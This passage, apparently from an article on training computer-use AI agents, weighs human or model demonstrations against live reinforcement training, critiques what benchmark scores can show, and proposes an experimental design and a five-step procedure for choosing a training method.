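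ANCHOR's models learned entirely by imitation, so its results weaken the case for human demonstrations but not for dense supervision. Two of the models scored close to zero before training, which makes it less likely that they already knew much about using computers. Live training alone would also be hardest for these two, because they would fail every attempt in most groups of eight.

Yang and colleagues made 64 attempts at each task. If Aguvis had a 3% chance of success on every task, all 64 attempts would fail only 14% of the time. But one pass through 725 tasks takes 46,400 attempts, and Aguvis gained 1.1 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained seven points from Wei and colleagues' recordings, about 1,000 trajectories that cost roughly $470 to collect. The models and test tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests demonstrations are cheaper for a weak model.

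Other methods fall between imitation and live training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes UI-S1 as "semi-online" because the method tries to bring some benefits of interaction to offline learning. Such methods could reduce the number of live machines a team needs, but they still depend on recordings.

### What high scores cannot settle

In tests by Yu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored 86.3% on OSWorld-Verified and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%. The developers haven't published how they trained these models to use computers, so we can't tell from the scores whether agents need demonstrations. Anthropic could have used millions of human recordings and little live practice, or the reverse. Training tasks that closely resembled OSWorld's could also explain part of the score.

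Comparing successive versions of a frontier model doesn't help much either, because a developer may change the model's size, general training, demonstrations and live tasks all at once. A higher score then reflects all of those changes.

This uncertainty also applies to the open systems. ComputerRL learned from closed-source models, ANCHOR from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and CUA-Gym from Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic trained Claude on human recordings, the open models benefited from those recordings indirectly, even if a paper correctly reports that its own training used no human demonstrations.

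### An experiment that would decide the matter

A fair test would start from one base model whose training data is public and contains no recordings of computer use. Researchers would train one copy on demonstrations alone, one on live rewards alone, and one on both. Each copy would get the same total budget for annotators, model calls, task writing, checkers, virtual machines and GPUs. The budget would be set in money rather than trajectories because a recorded demonstration and a live attempt cost different amounts.

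The copies trained only on live rewards should begin with easy tasks and large groups of attempts so that they have a reasonable chance to succeed. Otherwise, their failure might only show that one algorithm was a bad choice.

Researchers should measure scores at several points in the budget, because a final score can't show whether live training is impossible or only slow. If the live-only copies stay near zero throughout, this model needs demonstrations to start learning. If they reach the same score as the mixed copies but use more of the budget, demonstrations only reduce the amount of training needed.

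To test whether agents need demonstrations throughout training, the researchers could split the copies trained on both demonstrations and live episodes into two groups. Once the agents succeed regularly, one group would stop receiving demonstrations, and the money saved would pay for more live episodes for that group. If its scores then levelled off below the other group's, that would show that continuing the demonstrations was worthwhile.

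The test should use applications that appear in none of the training data, and it would need more tasks than OSWorld has. If two agents' success rates differ by five percentage points, and only one of the two succeeds on a fifth of the tasks, researchers would need about 625 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

They would also have to repeat the training. If scores have a standard deviation of two points across training runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points, and a five-point lead could be luck. With five runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. None of the studies above reports such a comparison.

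### Choosing a method for a new agent

Until someone runs that experiment, a team can let its own model's starting success rate guide the choice. The procedure has five steps.

1. Set aside the test before collecting any training data. It should include whole applications that the agent will never practise on. Keep a second, separate set of tasks for comparing methods and settings.

2. Measure where the model starts. Run it eight times on each of 100 training tasks and count how many tasks have both successes and failures. At *OSGym*'s average of 40 seconds per attempt, 100 virtual machines could finish in about five minutes. The average score can't replace this count. Look through some of the failures too, since a broken checker can make a capable model look hopeless.

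3. Choose what to train on first. The cut-offs in this table are rough guides:

| Result of the trial | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 of the 100 tasks have mixed results, and most always fail | Demonstrations, then another trial |
| Between 10 and 35 have mixed results | A small amount of each, then the one that improves scores more per dollar |
| More than 35 have mixed results | Live training |
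| Most tasks always succeed | Harder tasks, then another trial |
| No checker can score the tasks reliably | Demonstrations, or a model judge that people have tested on real attempts |

If a stronger agent can do the tasks, its recordings will probably cost less than human ones. Human recordings are still useful for software that no agent can operate yet. A small trial should come before a large purchase, because training on a little data can lower a model's score. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 300 trajectories, its score fell from 16.8% to 13.1%, and it recovered only with more data.

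4. Repeat the trial during training and respond to the cause of any plateau. If the agent fails certain tasks every time because it never tries the right action, add demonstrations of that action. If its attempts have all become alike, fine-tuning on its own varied successes may help, as it did in ComputerRL. If it passes nearly everything, give it harder tasks. A team that uses a model judge should also compare the judge's scores with checkers' scores on some tasks.

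5. Run the final test once, on several independently trained copies of the agent if the budget allows. If the team changes its training in response to the result, those tasks become development tasks, and it needs a new test set for the next version.
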